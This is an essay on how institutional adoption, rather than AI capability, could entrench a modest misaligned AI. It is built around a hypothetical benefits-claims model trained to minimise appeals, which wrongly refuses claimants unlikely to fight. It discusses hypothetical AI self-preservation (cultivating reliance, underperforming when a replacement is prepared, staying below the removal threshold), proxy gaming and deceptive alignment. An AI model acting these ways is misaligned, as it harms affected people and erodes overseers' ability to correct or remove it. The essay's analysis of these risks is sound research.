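# Human adoption as a substitute for AI capability: how institutions could entrench a modest AI system

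## How human adoption could stand in for AI capability

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Most writing about the danger of such systems describes a takeover, in which the system becomes capable enough to escape its developers' control, gathers money and computing power, and defeats the people who try to stop it. But a less capable system could also become entrenched, mostly through people's own choices. Firms and government offices connect a useful system to their records, authorize it to act, rebuild their procedures around it, and get rid of whatever did the job before. If the system then turns out to be misaligned, they may find it too expensive to switch off, even though it never resisted being shut down and would have failed if it had tried.

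A system is entrenched when it has become hard to remove, whoever or whatever made it so. Its adopter is the firm, agency or person that decides to use it and can decide to stop. Integration labor is the human work of connecting the system, authorizing it, certifying it and reorganizing around it. The question is whether this labor can substitute for capability in modest systems, meaning AI systems that can't take or hold power by their own efforts against human opposition. A system could outperform every specialist in its field and still be modest if a few administrators could shut it down whenever they agreed to.

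### Why being switched off would matter

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior caused by problems with a system's objectives rather than its competence. A trading program that tries to make money and guesses wrong about a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require the system to have feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise hold that a system can do great harm without consciousness or hostility.

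A system that plans toward almost any outcome has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't bring the outcome about once it is off. It has a similar reason to avoid retraining that would change its objectives. Carlsmith, following earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, includes both in a short list of goals that help with nearly any other goal. This reasoning applies only to systems that consider their own shutdown when they plan.

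Many misaligned systems might not seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid whose faulty objectives lead it to send power to town A and none to town B during certain storms. This harms town B, but the AI doesn't try to keep its position. Carlsmith thinks such systems are much less dangerous than ones that seek power, because they won't resist when people try to stop them, so it is hard to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it became enormous. The entrenchment argument is largely an attempt to explain why people might fail, or at least delay, even when the system doesn't resist.

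Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking AI system would need to seize a position: secrecy from the people monitoring it, success at hacking against the defenses of its day, computing power, money, and automated factories or human labor. Each comes with obstacles (a single semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars), and he warns that getting from seeking power to having it is not trivial. A system given its position by an adopter avoids nearly all of these obstacles. An administrator issues the password, and the system doesn't need secrecy because the arrangement is on record. A system's delegated access is the data, accounts, tools and decisions that people have opened to it in this way.

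Institutions can revoke access they have given an AI system, whereas a system that took access through its own capabilities could keep it against their wishes. The argument therefore depends on explaining how adopters who can revoke access at any moment reach a point where, in practice, they won't.

### A model that decides benefit claims

Suppose a regional office that pays disability benefits buys an AI model to decide claims. The model reads the application and the medical evidence, decides whether the claimant qualifies and writes the letter. Its developer trained it on old cases and counted a decision as good if no one appealed it, so the model learned to keep appeals down rather than to decide correctly. It leans toward approval when the file suggests the claimant would fight a refusal, and toward refusal when the claimant seems likely to give up. In testing, the two aims produced almost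 identical decisions, and neither the office nor the vendor has noticed the difference.

On the day it arrives, the model can turn a file into a recommendation that nobody has to follow. Everything else comes from people.

| What the model could not obtain alone | Who supplies it | What taking it back involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | Engineers link it to the claims register, tax records and medical files | Cutting the links, which takes an hour |
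| Credentials | An administrator creates an account that can open, amend and close claims | Disabling the account, which takes a minute |
| Security approval | A security officer certifies it for medical data | Nothing, though a replacement needs a certificate of its own |
| Legal authority | Legislators change the rules so that an automated decision counts as the office's decision | A further change, or staff to sign every decision |
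| Retrained staff | Managers move caseworkers from judging claims to handling complaints and odd cases | Months of training in judging claims |
| Software built on top | Contractors write payment, fraud and budgeting programs that read the model's output | Adapting each program, or rewriting it |
| Removal of the fallback | The office cancels its old rules software and leaves retiring caseworkers unreplaced | Hiring and rebuilding while new claims keep arriving |

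The fallback is whatever could do the job if the office removed the model: staff, skills, older software, or a rival product. Removal cost is everything the adopter loses or pays to stop using a system, including output lost during the change. After a few years, a technician in this office can still stop the model in a morning, but the office can't then decide that afternoon's claims, and people who live on the payments will notice within the month.

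### The argument, premise by premise

Stated for any adopter and any modest system, the argument runs:

1. Adopters give a useful system access to data, accounts, tools and decisions that it could not have obtained for itself.
2. To get the full benefit, they also change what surrounds the system (staff, procedures, rules, other software, the fallback), and these changes raise its removal cost.
3. A high removal cost gives leverage. The adopter will put up with conduct it would otherwise have ended, so long as putting up with it costs less than removal.
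4. None of this requires any capability in the system beyond being useful.

A misaligned system could gain a position that it could never have seized and that people find hard to take away. Leverage here means being able to affect outcomes, or to keep operating, because others would be worse off if they refused.

Anyone who has worked with old office software will probably accept the first two premises, at least for some systems. The argument depends mostly on the third, which is easy to accept too quickly because a high removal cost doesn't always protect the installed system.

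If a rival vendor's model could plug into the same records and take over next month, the office depends on having some AI decide its claims but hardly depends on this one. This reliance on having AI do the job is function dependence, and it continues even if the office changes vendors. Closing the training program for caseworkers creates this kind of dependence. System dependence is reliance on one particular AI system, as when budgeting software reads an undocumented field in this model's output. A rival product can end it. Only system dependence obviously shelters a particular misaligned model, and much of what looks like entrenchment may be function dependence.

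Function dependence could still protect a misaligned aim if the rival products shared it. Every vendor in this market might have trained its product on old case files and used appeals to measure error. The office could then keep changing suppliers and still wrong the same claimants. In a later essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith finds it plausible that some correlation in misalignment persists between successive generations of AI systems, and between systems that different companies train with similar techniques. The argument depends heavily on how strong this correlation is in practice, which is an empirical question.

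The office weighs its own loss from removing the model against its own loss from keeping it. Wrongly refused claimants count only when their trouble reaches the office, mostly through appeals, which this model keeps low. So the office may never compare the two losses. The people a system harms may also not be the people it serves, which matters for the main objection to the argument, that people integrate only what serves them.

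The fourth premise looks like the safest of the four, but it holds only if the misalignment stays hidden, or seems tolerable, until the integration labor is done. Adopters don't knowingly build their operations around a system that is visibly working against them, which is why Carlsmith calls usefulness a bottleneck on deployment. The condition could be met in three ways. First, the system could deceive its testers, but deceiving them that well would take much more capability than being useful does. Second, it could behave properly on every input the testers tried and later go wrong on others, without any deception. Third, the adopter could see the fault and accept it for the short-term gain. Carlsmith allows for all three, but the argument about modest systems can rely comfortably only on the second and third. The benefits model is an example of the second.

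### Reliance the system cultivates, and reliance it doesn't

So far the benefits model has only decided claims. In another version of the story, it tries to make itself hard to remove. It might advise the managers who consult it that the old rules software is no longer worth the license fee. It might encourage contractors to use output fields that no other product provides, or take special care with the files the deputy director likes to check. Carlsmith's 2021 report counts this as power-seeking, and its examples include attempts to "increase human reliance on them", alongside hacking and making backup copies. The report also notes that a power-seeking system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling people things they want.

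Cultivation requires more of the system than the fourth premise states. Carlsmith's later essay lists the conditions for an AI to seek power in the worrying way. The AI has to make plans and act on them coherently, and the plans it considers have to include ones that gain it power. It has to care about consequences over a period long enough to acquire the power and then use it. The attempt also has to look worthwhile overall, given how good the alternative is, how likely the attempt is to fail and how bad failure would be. To illustrate the time condition, he describes a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which might benefit from hacking into extra computers but doesn't have time. Office procedures take years to form around a piece of software, so a model that treats each claim as a separate task, and cares about nothing beyond it, has no use for a position it will hold in three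 years.

But cultivating reliance carries unusually little risk for a system that does look that far ahead. Stealing computing power exposes a system to detection and punishment. Doing its job very well and recommending that it be used more exposes it to very little, and if the plan fails, the system is no worse off than an ordinary product that lost a contract. In Carlsmith's terms, the system's best way of going rogue would for a long time be nearly the same as its best way of behaving well. That makes the strategy hard to catch, and it also means that the adopter gets what it paid for during that time.

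The version in which the system does nothing fits the fourth premise much better, but it has a different weakness. Integration labor would entrench an honest claims model just as firmly as a misaligned one, so if most of the systems that people adopt are honest, most entrenched systems will be too. The remaining claim is that when an office does adopt a bad system, removing it will happen later or cost more than if the office had kept its caseworkers. That would be a real harm, but far less serious than takeover.

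### Where the argument comes from

This idea is older than computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in the Christchurch *Press*. He proposed that machines were evolving much as animals do, that people were spending their working lives tending them, and that humanity should destroy them all at once. If readers thought this impossible in the present state of affairs, he wrote, that only proved that their servitude had already begun. He was arguing, in effect, that people can depend on machines so heavily that removing them becomes too difficult. His 1872 satirical novel, *Erewhon*, expands the letter into a treatise by a scholar in an imaginary country, who says of the machines that "they serve that they may rule". The scholar convinces his countrymen, who destroy every machine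 invented in the previous 271 years.

Butler was at least half joking, and his machines are steam engines, which have no aims to misalign. The dependence he describes is also always on what machines do, rather than on any particular machine. His scholar says that machines bear no grudge when people scrap a whole class of them, provided that people build a better class in its place. Any individual engine can therefore be scrapped, which makes it hard to apply the argument to a particular AI system.

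The closest modern version of the idea of influence through service comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano reasons that machine learning tries an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Behavior aimed at gaining influence would also score well, because a system in training gains influence by scoring well. Early on, such systems would gain influence by "making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They would provide services, give sensible policy advice and make people happy. Christiano also describes systems that optimize a proxy at the expense of what people wanted, such as police systems that reduce complaints by suppressing them. The benefits model is a smaller, related case.

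This account covers some of the cases between a system that cultivates reliance and one that does nothing, because Christiano's concern applies to more than one kind of training. The trial and error could also be engineers adjusting an automated company until it performs better. If a vendor kept whichever version of its model lost the fewest customers, it might end up with one that was awkward to stop using, though neither the vendor nor the model had planned that.

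But Christiano's scenario does eventually depend on AI capability. A shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, sets off failures across many automated systems at once, and afterward the systems are sophisticated enough that people probably can't get rid of them. Leaders keep their nominal authority but find that the institutions beneath them no longer obey. One commenter on the post complained that its wording misled readers into thinking the scenario had no robot armies, when the systems would by then control or create whatever military force mattered. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, and he named two separate obstacles to going back. People would have no other options, which could also happen with a modest system, and the system could stop them, which a modest system could not do.

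Sam Clarke asked why people in Christiano's story couldn't simply reverse course, and gave the fullest list of obstacles. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes five:

- Each firm or agency gains in the short run from using the AI, even if all of them lose together.
- People who profit from it lobby against limits.
- Nobody can say for certain that things are going badly, because the measurable results look good.
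- Society comes to depend on the AI and loses the skills to replace it.
- The AI systems themselves oppose correction.

Clarke thinks the first three mostly cause delay, and that dependency and opposition could make the situation permanent. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that those two were the main reasons to expect it.

A modest system could benefit from dependency in particular, which Clarke explains by comparison with electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the long-run future worse, people would modify the grid and attack the research, but they would hardly give electricity up. AI would also cause deskilling, because people would close most medical and law schools once AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers. The comparison is persuasive that people would keep using AI, but it gives little reason to think they would stay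 with any one supplier, since households do change electricity companies. Clarke also assumes from the outset that AI is running a very large part of the economy.

Among Clarke's historical cases, farming is a better precedent for a modest AI system than the British colonisation of New Zealand. Early farmers could not go back to foraging, because their numbers had grown past what foraging could feed and they had probably lost some of the skills. No misaligned agent was involved. In New Zealand, Māori tribes welcomed trade with the British and were better off for it at first, and tribes without guns fared terribly against tribes that had them. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. When Māori and British interests later diverged, the British resorted to broken agreements, confiscation and war. Shah found this example close to how such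 a failure might go with AI. Although it starts with adoption, it ends with a party that could win by force. Clarke calls the historical evidence far from decisive.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) makes the plainest statement that people would hand over control without a fight. Duncan Sabien wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, but the series' authors speak for themselves rather than for MIRI. Sabien predicts that humans will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will miss whatever chance there is to take them back. In one illustration, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. The firm that checks each recommendation makes far fewer trades than the firm that obeys blindly, and therefore earns far less money.

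In another illustration, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving a hundred lives a week to saving two hundred. If it later proposes to remove the AI, people will see a hundred more deaths a week rather than a return to last year's normal. That seems psychologically right, and it explains how an AI can become harder to remove with no change in the technology, because people have got used to the better result. Sabien adds a story from 1931, when the US government considered cutting the nation's electric power for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. After an outcry, it settled for one minute of voluntary dimming.

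The essay is close to the argument about modest systems, but its subject is superintelligence, AI that substantially outstrips people in every intellectual capacity. MIRI's newsletter *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes it in those terms, and Sabien says outright that today's systems are not powerful enough to threaten humanity. Sabien also concedes that modern AI reduces switching costs, because it can convert old data and rebuild old software in the background, and that most adopters readily trade up when a better model appears. This doesn't weaken Sabien's argument, which is about the best system available, the one everyone will be trading up to. But it nearly defeats the argument that a modest system could become entrenched, unless something other than data formats and old code holds the system in place, because the progress that makes a claims model worth buying also makes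 its replacement easier to install.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. These institutions serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they argue, and would have less reason to do so once machines could take those roles. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, before the machines are ready, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive. In the benefits office, a young caseworker might read the news and retrain for another job, so the office would start losing the staff it could fall back on before anyone decided to remove them.

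*Gradual Disempowerment* gives good support to the claim that nobody has to intend the result. However, its scenario involves AI that outcompetes people in almost every social role, and it is about how whole societies drift. People in a country could lose much of their influence this way even if the country replaced its AI systems every six months, so no single system would have to become entrenched.

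The nearest thing to the claim about modest systems in this literature is recent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find intervention harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. A system with fairly limited abilities, they add, can become highly consequential through wide deployment or a critical role. They write a system's effective power as

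$$P_{\text{effective}} = F(c, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

where $c$ stands for cognitive capabilities, $a$ for autonomy, $r$ for access to resources, $d$ for delegated authority, $k$ for coordination and coupling with other systems, and $\eta$ for the surrounding institutions and controls. In this notation, the thesis that adoption can stand in for capability says that a large $r$ and $d$, both of them gifts from people, can make up for a small $c$. Sienicki and Sienicki don't go that far. They leave $F$ unspecified, deny that raising any one factor must raise risk, and note that tested fallbacks and retained expertise can keep the cost of interruption down. They identify a possibility and offer no measure of how often it occurs.

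### Whose leverage is it?

If the benefits office really does depend on the product, the vendor is usually the first to gain. It can raise the price at renewal, refuse a change the office has asked for, or threaten to withdraw the product. The model can do none of these things, and the vendor can replace it. If an update keeps the same interface but switches to a differently trained model, the office is as dependent on the vendor as before, but the tendency to refuse people who won't appeal is gone. A vendor's hold on its customers might protect a misaligned system or lead to its removal, depending on what the vendor knows and wants. In one real case, the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

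Adopters can hold leverage too. A director who tells the ministry that the claims system can't accommodate a new rule before next year gains a year, whether or not that is true. Clarke's example of interested parties protecting an algorithm is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were considering new rules for it. The lobbying may have protected the company's ranking software, but Facebook did the lobbying and held the influence.

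The caseworkers have lost leverage. They could once have refused to apply a policy they thought cruel, and the office would have struggled without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of pressure from workers in general. The model does not necessarily inherit that leverage. A strike works because strikers can stop working and say what would bring them back. A model that decides every claim it receives exerts no such pressure, and whoever controls the servers gains the power to halt the work.

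Even a passive model has leverage in a weak sense, because it stays in operation when stopping it would be expensive, as a bridge in the middle of a town does. A misaligned model differs in that its continued operation keeps pushing decisions in a direction nobody chose. The expense of removing it benefits the model's aim, and not just the product's name or the vendor's revenue, only if that aim survives updates and repairs, which it might. If the treasury has based three years of budgets on the model's refusal rate, correcting the model will mean finding more money for benefits, so the office may hesitate to ask the vendor for a fix even when the fix is free.

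A model would have leverage in the full sense, as a striking worker does, only if its conduct depended on its position. For example, it might work worse when somebody began preparing a replacement, or keep its bias just below the level at which removing it would be worth the trouble. Carlsmith's conditions on planning and time horizon fully apply here, and so do the consequences of failure. If a modest system openly let its work slide in protest, it would give the office new evidence of misalignment and a reason to finally go through the trouble of removing it. Staying below the threshold is less risky for the system, but it would need a fair estimate of how much trouble its removal would cause, which the office itself has probably never worked out.

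## The objection that people integrate only what serves them

A modest system that lets its work slide in protest gives its adopter a reason to get rid of it. Skeptics can turn that observation into an objection to the whole argument. People connect AI systems to their work because the systems help them, and they will disconnect any system that stops helping, so a misaligned system can never have more influence than people find it worthwhile to lend. The objection contains four claims, each of which puts a different limit on the system:

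1. Adopters select useful systems. One whose aims make it bad at the job never gets a login.
2. Adopters widen a system's access only after it has performed well, so most faults come to light while little depends on the system.
3. Adopters can withdraw access. The system keeps its position only as long as they let it.
4. A system that uses its position against its adopter loses the position, which leaves it very little to do with its influence.

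The claims can also make up for one another when one fails. An office that chose its claims-processing model badly would lose little if it could drop the model next month. Even if it could never drop the model, it would lose little if it had tested the model well enough beforehand. So the entrenchment argument requires cases in which selection, testing and withdrawal all fail for the same system, not just examples of people buying bad software.

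### AI as normal technology

The most thorough defense of this outlook is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects over decades, with people in charge throughout. They were arguing mainly against predictions of superintelligence rather than the entrenchment argument, but their essay can be used to support all four claims.

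Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear a loss of control imagine that AI systems will become more capable, then gain power, then escape control. Many of them doubt that anyone could keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, but they want people to stop it from turning into power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, doubling a claims model's accuracy wouldn't change what its login lets it access.

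This is why they can accept technical progress without giving up the objection. In May 2026, they and three colleagues acknowledged in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that there was mounting evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

But the distinction between capability and power doesn't settle the question about modest systems, because the entrenchment argument relies on it too. Both sides think people decide how much power a modest system gets, and they disagree about how well people decide. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as both a prediction and a prescription, and it is sometimes hard to tell which they mean. They write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. The prescription is good advice, but the entrenchment argument is about what happens when adopters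 don't follow it.

They leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They acknowledge that markets can fail, and say they are describing the median outcome. In the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong.

### Useful to whom?

The claim that adopters select useful systems rests mostly on market forces. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main evidence is self-driving cars, where they think safety and commercial success went together. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise moved faster, lost its license and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. This is a small sample of three companies and a fourth, Tesla, whose outcome is undecided. A regulator also contributed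 to the result by revoking Cruise's license, so the example is better evidence for the effect of markets backed by a regulator than for the effect of markets alone.

Even a market that works well selects for what is useful to the buyer, who may not be the person affected. When a benefits office buys a model to decide claims, for example, it is the claimants who live with the decisions. A model that wrongly refuses people who won't appeal costs the office little and brings it few complaints.

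Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this kind of failure. They list American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, and explain that companies could do this because the harm fell on other people. Social media is their more recent example, where market forces fell short and regulators were slow to act. After a car crash, people can usually work out whether the product failed, and if it did, the maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing a social harm to a ranking algorithm is much harder, and researchers still dispute the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. The benefits model would resemble social media, because a letter wrongly refusing benefits looks like any other refusal letter.

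The objector's answer is to make buyers pay for harm to others, through liability, inspections, standards or compulsory disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies stop racing to neglect safety once they have to bear the cost of doing so. The history of those industries lends this answer strong support. But the objection then depends largely on legislators and courts, who have to notice the harm first, rather than on buyers, who look after themselves without prompting.

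Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency and auditing rules that both camps in the AI debate support. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had accepted their account of slow economic change but not their reassurance about risk. They responded that the two arguments are separate, since someone attacking with AI doesn't have to wait for any organization to adopt it. A claims model does depend on an organization adopting it, so the argument from slow adoption applies to it in full.

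The military exclusion leaves a larger gap, because the objection could fail for armies even if it holds for hospitals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal, points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for all lawful purposes. Armies often buy in secret, fear falling behind their enemies, and seldom have to compensate the people they harm. Markets and liability therefore probably restrain them less than they restrain any other large adopter.

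### Access that a system has to earn

In their section on misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the adoption process filters out badly behaved systems, because a system has to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and it would be shut down and redesigned immediately, well before it could be put in charge of a factory.

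They also have evidence that institutions adopt AI slowly when the stakes are high. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning that base decisions about individuals on predictions of their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these relied on regression and other decades-old statistics, and none used transformers, the kind of model behind current chatbots.

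Their best-known opponents partly agree with them. In late 2025 the two wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of these opponents, whose scenario, AI 2027, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. All five expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable enough, until AI can do virtually everything that top human workers do. They also expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, and advise treating every system as possibly misaligned.

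The amount of access matters as well as its timing. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task requires. Under it, the claims model could read medical files but not alter them, and could approve payments only up to a set sum. Narayanan and Kapoor would combine this rule with audits, live monitoring and cutoffs that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures would limit the damage from faults that testing missed.

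But tests reveal only the faults they measure, and adopters mostly measure what is easy to count. The benefits model would pass every stage of a cautious rollout if the office judged it by counting appeals. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this reply. Epic, a medical records software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why institutions are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals had adopted this one after it passed its maker's tests.

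The objector can fairly answer that somebody did catch the fault, because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. The benefits office, however, never learns which refused claimants were entitled to money unless it pays a caseworker to re-examine a random sample of refusals. That check would be cheap and would probably reveal the model's fault within weeks. So earned access works as the objection says when adopters check results against something other than the target the system learned to hit. Experiments would have to measure how often users notice such faults unaided.

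A different reply is that much adoption skips the stages. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Much of this use bypassed the institutions where these people work. A doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing without a contract, training session or committee.

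Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that having access to a tool is different from depending on it for serious work. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Doctors also remain subject to malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. The two sides' figures for clinical use differ so much that they probably measure different things.

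For entrenchment, the kind of use matters more than either figure. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has given it no credentials and can stop tomorrow. Such informal use spreads quickly but is easy to end, apart from whatever skill the doctor loses. Formal integration is much harder to undo, and it goes through the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The AI Futures Project's evidence weakens the claim that access follows careful testing, but it does much less to show that anyone will be unable to stop using AI.

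Competition could still speed up the formal process. Every office might prefer to have a person check each decision, but drop the check because neighboring offices process claims faster without one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a human has to approve every action, the human usually becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement loses to a less safe competitor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI might produce work that no longer reflects the people's values and still outcompete people working alone.

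*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the "business sense" prediction, arguing that AI laboratories racing each other have a reason to accept errors if doing so is faster. This is only partly relevant, since Narayanan and Kapoor were predicting what the laboratories' customers would tolerate. But it would matter if every supplier raced, because customers could then choose only among poorly controlled products. The objector can reply that monitoring and audits cost much less than approving every decision, so competition needn't eliminate them, and that regulators can require them of everyone at once. That reply seems right for a benefits agency, which has almost no competitors, but much less so for a trading firm.

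### Taking access back

Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of successful withdrawal. A regulator revoked Cruise's license. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, led to circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend building systems whose actions people can reverse. If an adopter only wants a better product, switching to a rival vendor may be enough.

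Sienicki and Sienicki's work on catastrophic risk gives this claim some support. They hold that dependence, temporary delegation and even an interruption of control do not amount to permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, a benefits office that needs two years to retrain its caseworkers has a serious problem but hasn't permanently lost control.

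The trouble with the claim is that an adopter chooses a system under one set of circumstances and reconsiders it under another. When the office bought the model, it compared the model with a staff of experienced caseworkers. Five years later, it compares the model with a training program that has no trainees. It may have judged correctly both times and still have a system it wouldn't choose if it were starting fresh. Economists describe this with separate thresholds for entering an arrangement and for leaving it.

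Influence can also grow through use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI adviser that can only answer questions and whose influence isn't fixed from outside. It relates this to economic models of habit formation and of competition with switching costs, in which a supplier also shapes future demand for what it supplies. After taking the claims model's advice every day for a year, a manager may be less able to judge that advice than at the start.

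Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow change also counts against them here. They describe how factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganized the work and changed how they hired and trained people. This is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it also means that a factory that has made these changes can't easily return to steam, because it would have to reverse them. In the guide they mention that air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing. An institution that is slow to adopt a bad system will probably also be slow to remove it.

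The objector can answer that a factory that can't return to steam can still buy its next motor from another company. This is a strong reply to concerns about system dependence, but it doesn't address function dependence. Slow adoption also gives an office years to notice a problem before it dismisses its last caseworker.

Competition makes withdrawal harder in some markets. A firm that is the only one to disconnect its AI loses customers to rivals that keep theirs. A regulator can solve this by withdrawing the product from every firm, if it has the authority and is willing to accept the disruption.

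### Turning on the adopter

The last claim sounds almost true by definition. A modest system can't defeat people who oppose it, so it loses if it openly works against its adopter. The objector can add that this influence isn't really the system's own, since it disappears when the system tries to use it for anything the adopter dislikes.

The usual reply is that a misaligned system may serve people well until it has a reason not to. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves properly during testing and early use, then does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and a deceptive system would still have to get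 past financial controls, safety rules and other checks that have nothing to do with AI.

The AI Futures Project compares these controls to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The comparison comes from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which ordinary precautions work against ordinary enemies but nothing works against Mossad. The project adds that intelligence agencies don't rely on computer security alone and also try to make sure their own people aren't working for the other side. The point is serious when the AI is a superintelligence. But the project concedes that if AI stayed limited and did not act as an agent, controls like these "might work indefinitely".

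That concession matters a great deal because a modest system is by definition one that people could stop. Much of the published criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor is about systems that people couldn't stop, so it can't be used as it stands to defend the entrenchment argument. A modest system that waits before acting still has to overcome people's efforts to stop it when it does act. It could do great damage that day by deleting records or paying out money, but this wouldn't secure it a lasting position.

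A better reply is that the system may never act against its adopter. The benefits model wrongs claimants year after year while producing the results the office measures. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an even milder case, in which people lose influence to a single AI that has no rivals and acts within a commitment to their welfare. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the same loss to competition among many systems. In the single-AI case, people keep formal authority but lose the ability to exercise it, and the AI gives them no occasion to remove it. The paper quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political writer, who feared a mild and provident government that would keep its citizens "in perpetual childhood".

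The objector can reasonably reply that if the adopter is content, and would be with full information, the system's influence stays within limits the adopter accepts. The objector can add that influence is limited even when the adopter isn't content, because at some level of harm removal becomes worthwhile. That is true, but the level depends on the cost of removal, and the adopter mostly doesn't count harm to claimants. The objection therefore does establish a limit on influence, but the limit rises with every program that contractors build on the model, because each one makes removal more expensive.

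### The exchange over gradual disempowerment

There is much the same dispute, on a larger scale, about the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Critics argue that human ownership, taxation and law would keep people in control.

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, makes the most detailed case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if people no longer earn wages, they will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy may push their pay down to the cost of running them. People could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. He takes seriously the danger that this could leave a few people with a great deal of power and most with little. But he puts the chance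 that everyone loses power, even with the technical problem of alignment solved, at perhaps a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond.

Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so Davidson's safeguards rely more on the state just as people's influence over it weakens. People can also keep formal control but lose real influence. Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who once had a large say in setting and spending them and now has almost none. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses a lifetime's savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People who live entirely on capital lack wages as a fallback,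 in the sense used for the benefits office.

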